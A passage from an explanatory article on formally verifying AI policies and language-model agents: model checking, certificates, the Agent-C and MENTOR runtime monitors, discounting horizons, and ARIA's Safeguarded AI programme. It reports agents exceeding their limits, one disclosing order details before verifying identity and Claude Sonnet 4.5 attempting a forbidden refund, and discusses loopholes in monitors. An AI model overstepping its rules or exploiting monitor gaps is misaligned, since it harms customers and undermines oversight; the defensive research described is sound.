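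If a stricter rule required that no bridge ever fail, any path to a failed bridge would be a counterexample. The chain contains such paths because the failure probability is above 0. If maintenance never speeds up decay, each of these paths takes at least seven years, during which some bridge passes through every rating from 7 down to 0. PRISM 4.11 can produce counterexamples for plain "always" properties like this one. If the rule instead limited the probability of failure to 1%, a counterexample would usually have to be a set of failing paths with a combined probability above 1%.

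To learn why the policy fails, Gross changed what it observes and checked it again. When the input always indicated the last four years of the plan, the probability of failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. This suggests that the policy has learned to neglect maintenance near the end, because a bridge collapse in year 21 carries no penalty. The main cause is this cutoff rather than discounting, since a discount factor of 0.99 still gives year 20 about 82% of the weight of year 0.

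Like the reward, the 5% rule doesn't account for the condition of the bridges at the end of the plan, so a policy can pass while leaving all three close to collapse in year 20. A designer could prevent this by adding a second rule about their final condition. Massiani and colleagues require this kind of rule for planning over a limited horizon.

### Repairing a policy, and policies with memory

Model checking can also guide repairs. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, without training. The language models could then correct the weights by comparing the network's actions with a set of optimal ones and by reading the probability Storm computed. In 18 runs across three environments, the first version already reached the best possible probability.

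A harder test used a safety requirement about fuel reserves. All six runs ended with a policy that met it. In one run, corrections from the set of optimal actions raised the network's accuracy to 98.4% but caused the policy to violate the requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the policy met it again. Choosing a policy by accuracy alone would have kept the unsafe version, because one wrong action in a critical state is enough to violate a safety requirement.

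COOL-MC supports only discrete states and actions and memoryless policies. For a formula such as "visit the depot, then the desk", the engineer has to use the product of the model and the formula's automaton. This is harder for discounted LTL with several discount factors, because an optimal policy can need unlimited memory.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies Storm to language models under the same restriction. Most language-model agents don't meet this restriction, because they choose each action based on a long record of earlier messages and results.

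### Certificates

An engineer can't list every state of a system that moves continuously, such as a drone, but a certificate makes this unnecessary. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state and satisfies a few conditions that together imply the desired property. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that a certificate can be hard to find but is far easier to check.

One common type limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It has three conditions:

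1. No state has a negative number.
2. Every unsafe state has a number of at least 1.
3. From every state, the expected number at the next step is no higher than the current number.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the number assigned to the starting state. For the delivery robot's policy of taking the ramp, a valid certificate assigns 0.1 to the depot and the ramp, 0 to the desk and 1 to the spilled state. On the ramp, the expected next number is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the third condition holds. The certificate proves that the load spills with probability at most 0.1.

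Each condition concerns a single step, but the proof covers a run of any length. If the battery is certain to leak 10,000 steps after the robot crosses the rubble, the third condition requires every state from the rubble to the leak to have a number of at least 1. Discounting would remove this guarantee. If the checker multiplied the next number by 0.9 before comparing it, a state 50 steps before a certain leak could have the number 0.9^50, or about 0.005.

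For complex systems, engineers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A verifier searches for states that break a condition, and the engineers add these to the training data and retrain the network. Ammann's thesis presents neural certificates as a promising way to handle neural controllers, for example on a power grid, where an exact formula for the proof may be impossible to find.

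### Checking a language-model agent's actions

A language-model agent acts mainly through tool calls, such as looking up an order or booking a flight. A runtime monitor checks each call against a set of rules before it runs. The monitor doesn't need a model of the customer or the web, but it can't guarantee in advance how well the agent will do its task.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor named Agent-C for rules about the order of actions. In one test, a customer wanted to return a camera, and the agent was supposed to confirm the customer's identity first. An agent with another safeguard, DynaGuard, looked up the order at once and disclosed its details. In LTL, the rule is

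¬lookup W identified

The operator W, "weak until", works like U except that the second event doesn't have to happen. An agent that never looks up an order therefore satisfies the rule without identifying anyone. Agent-C's own rule also requires that the identification succeeded and that the order belongs to the identified customer.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and uses a logic solver to check whether the record still satisfies every rule. If it doesn't, the language model must generate a different call. Kamath and colleagues tested this on retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, a standard set of customer-service tests. They measured conformance, which is how well the agents followed the rules, and utility, which is the share of tasks the agents completed while following them.

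| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The perfect conformance largely follows from the design, because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its formulas. The increase in completed tasks is more informative, since a monitor could achieve perfect conformance by blocking every call.

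Open-weight models had a much lower average conformance on their own, at 38%. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, raised this to 74%, and AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, raised it to 82%. DynaGuard also cut Qwen3-32B's utility on the retail tasks from 26% without a safeguard to 10%, while AgentSpec raised it to 37% and Agent-C to 53%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may break the rules less often, but the blocking doesn't depend on the model's quality.

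Writing a rule in the prompt is a weaker safeguard. In another test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund even though its instructions forbade it.

### From a written manual to formulas

Companies usually write their rules in plain language, and translating them into temporal logic is difficult even for experts. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates the translation. One language model writes formulas from the manual, and a second writes example runs and marks each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares these marks with the formulas' results. Where they differ, the first model revises its formulas or disputes the mark. A third model settles the remaining disagreements.

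Their main example is a manual for booking business trips. For a route from x to y, it leads to these requirements:

- The agent must check the distance before it books: ¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y).
- It must not book a flight if the distance is below 500 km: G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y)).
- It must complete a booking: F(booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y)).

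Each route has its own copy of the formulas, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. A separate rule allows business class only if the traveler has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. MENTOR passes that rule to a logic solver because plain LTL can't compare the contents of a tool call.

The agent's run then goes as follows:

| Step | Proposed call | Result |
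|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Book travel | Blocked, because the agent hasn't checked the distance |
| 3 | Check the distance from Toronto to Chicago | Allowed, and the answer is 700 km |
| 4 | Book a flight in business class | Blocked, because there is no urgent reason |
| 5 | Book a flight in economy class | Allowed, and the booking succeeds |

MENTOR also looks ahead, while Agent-C tests only the record so far. MENTOR turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. A call counts as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable. Suppose an agent must email the customer a receipt after every payment. If it pays before it has the customer's email address, the customer may refuse to give one. A test of the record so far allows the payment, but the game marks it as unsafe until the agent has the address.

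The third formula keeps the agent from stopping too early. MENTOR blocks the call that ends the run until a booking has succeeded, and suggests calls that would bring the agent closer to one. Anand and colleagues found that without these suggestions, an agent can keep repeating blocked calls. In tests across eight domains, small open-weight models with MENTOR complied better than proprietary models without it.

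Both monitors add work to each run. Agent-C runs its solver at every step and must generate new text whenever it blocks a call. MENTOR builds its formulas and its game once per manual, but needs a language model during each run to interpret the task and the tools' outputs. This one-time setup makes most sense for a workflow that a company repeats often.

Systems in which one agent delegates work to others need more rules of this kind. For example, G(delegated → F(completed ∨ failed)) requires every delegated task to eventually either complete or fail, so that no task is lost between agents.

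None of these rules has a discount. Agent-C and MENTOR treat a breach at the thousandth call the same as one at the first, and COOL-MC's bridge properties weigh every year up to the cutoff equally. Discounting enters only through training, as in the factor of 0.99 for the bridge agent. Keeping it out of the checks is right for safety requirements, because a discounted check would give too little weight to the same distant violations that the trained agent may neglect.

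### Event horizons and the length of a run

The choice hardly matters for short runs. The flight booking takes five steps and the bridge plan takes 20, so both end well before the event horizon, even with a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01.

Current agents can work for much longer. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If an agent makes one tool call a minute, the event horizons for a margin of 0.01 are:

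| Discount factor per call | Event horizon in calls | Time at one call a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 44 minutes |
| 0.99 | 459 | 7.7 hours |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 3.2 days |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 32 days |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a coding agent can introduce a fault in the morning and ignore the crash it will cause the next day. If the software discounts per token (the small unit of text a language model produces at a time), the same factor gives an event horizon of 459 tokens, which may cover only a few calls.

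An undiscounted monitor has no event horizon within a run. It only has to store the list of rules that are still open, and this takes no more memory at call 50,000 than at call 5 if the number of routes or customers stays the same. But it stops checking when the run ends, and an agent's code may stay in use for years afterwards.

### What a pass leaves open

A model checker proves that a labeled model satisfies a formula, but the result may not hold for the real agent if the model or its labels are wrong. If the delivery robot's sensor can't detect acid, "spill" stays false during an acid leak and G ¬spill passes. MENTOR has a similar weakness because it relies on a language model to read the tools' outputs. If the language model misreads a distance of 400 km as 4,000 km, the shield allows a flight it should block, even though its game and formulas are correct.

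The effect of small errors in a model's probabilities grows with the length of the run. Suppose a policy is safe in the model, but the real system has a 0.001 chance of a violation at each step, which the model leaves out. The true probability of a violation is 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000. Gross's bridge model uses artificial decay rates for most ratings, and it assumes that inspectors always know a bridge's true condition, although in practice their ratings differ by several points. He therefore warns against reading too much into the 3.55%.

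A formula can also pass because its condition never occurs. The rule against short flights holds trivially if distance_small is never true, perhaps because the software mixes up miles and kilometers. An engineer can catch this by checking that the condition can occur. If the system has a model, PRISM 4.11 can return an example path on which it does; otherwise, the engineer needs test runs that trigger each rule.

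The evaluation may be too lenient. Anand and colleagues found that SOP-Bench, which tests whether agents follow written procedures, accepts some incorrect runs because it doesn't check the contents of the relevant tool calls.

From a finite run, we can confirm F goal if the robot arrives, but we can never confirm that every future request will eventually get an answer. MENTOR deals with this by interpreting "eventually" as "before the run ends", which makes the formula testable but changes its meaning. It also leaves a loophole, because an agent that never tries to end its run breaks no rule until an outside limit stops it, much like the robot that stays in the depot.

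A policy that meets its specification in a model may do so for reasons that don't hold in the real world. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy reached the highest survival probability the model allows, but further analysis showed that it based its decisions mostly on earlier doses and much less on the patient's changing condition. This works as long as patients resemble those in the records, but the survival probability doesn't show how the policy would perform on patients who differ from them.

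### Safeguarded AI and its change of direction

The largest AI verification plan mentioned so far is Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that davidad started at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original 2024 plan was to demonstrate that advanced AI can do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

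The programme has since changed course in two steps. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the end of a competition to develop specialized AI for the verification work. Davidad had come to expect that ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for the competition went to the programme's tools for modelling and proof.

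ARIA later also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, but this proved wrong. Ammann, who has succeeded davidad as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Davidad remains as technical adviser.

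The programme now aims to have large numbers of AI agents write software and designs, together with proofs that the work is correct. Eight projects with £22 million in funding will test this on targets that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. One precedent is the seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks in an American defense project, including on a manned helicopter. Such proofs have so far required much more effort as systems grow, and the programme depends on AI being able to supply that effort.

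The shift makes the programme less dependent on verifying an AI system's own policy, since a proof about software is valid whoever wrote the software. The programme still covers neural controllers and temporal specifications. One such specification in Ammann's thesis limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, without discounting later harm. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and their assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so the programme is also funding ways for people to write and audit them.
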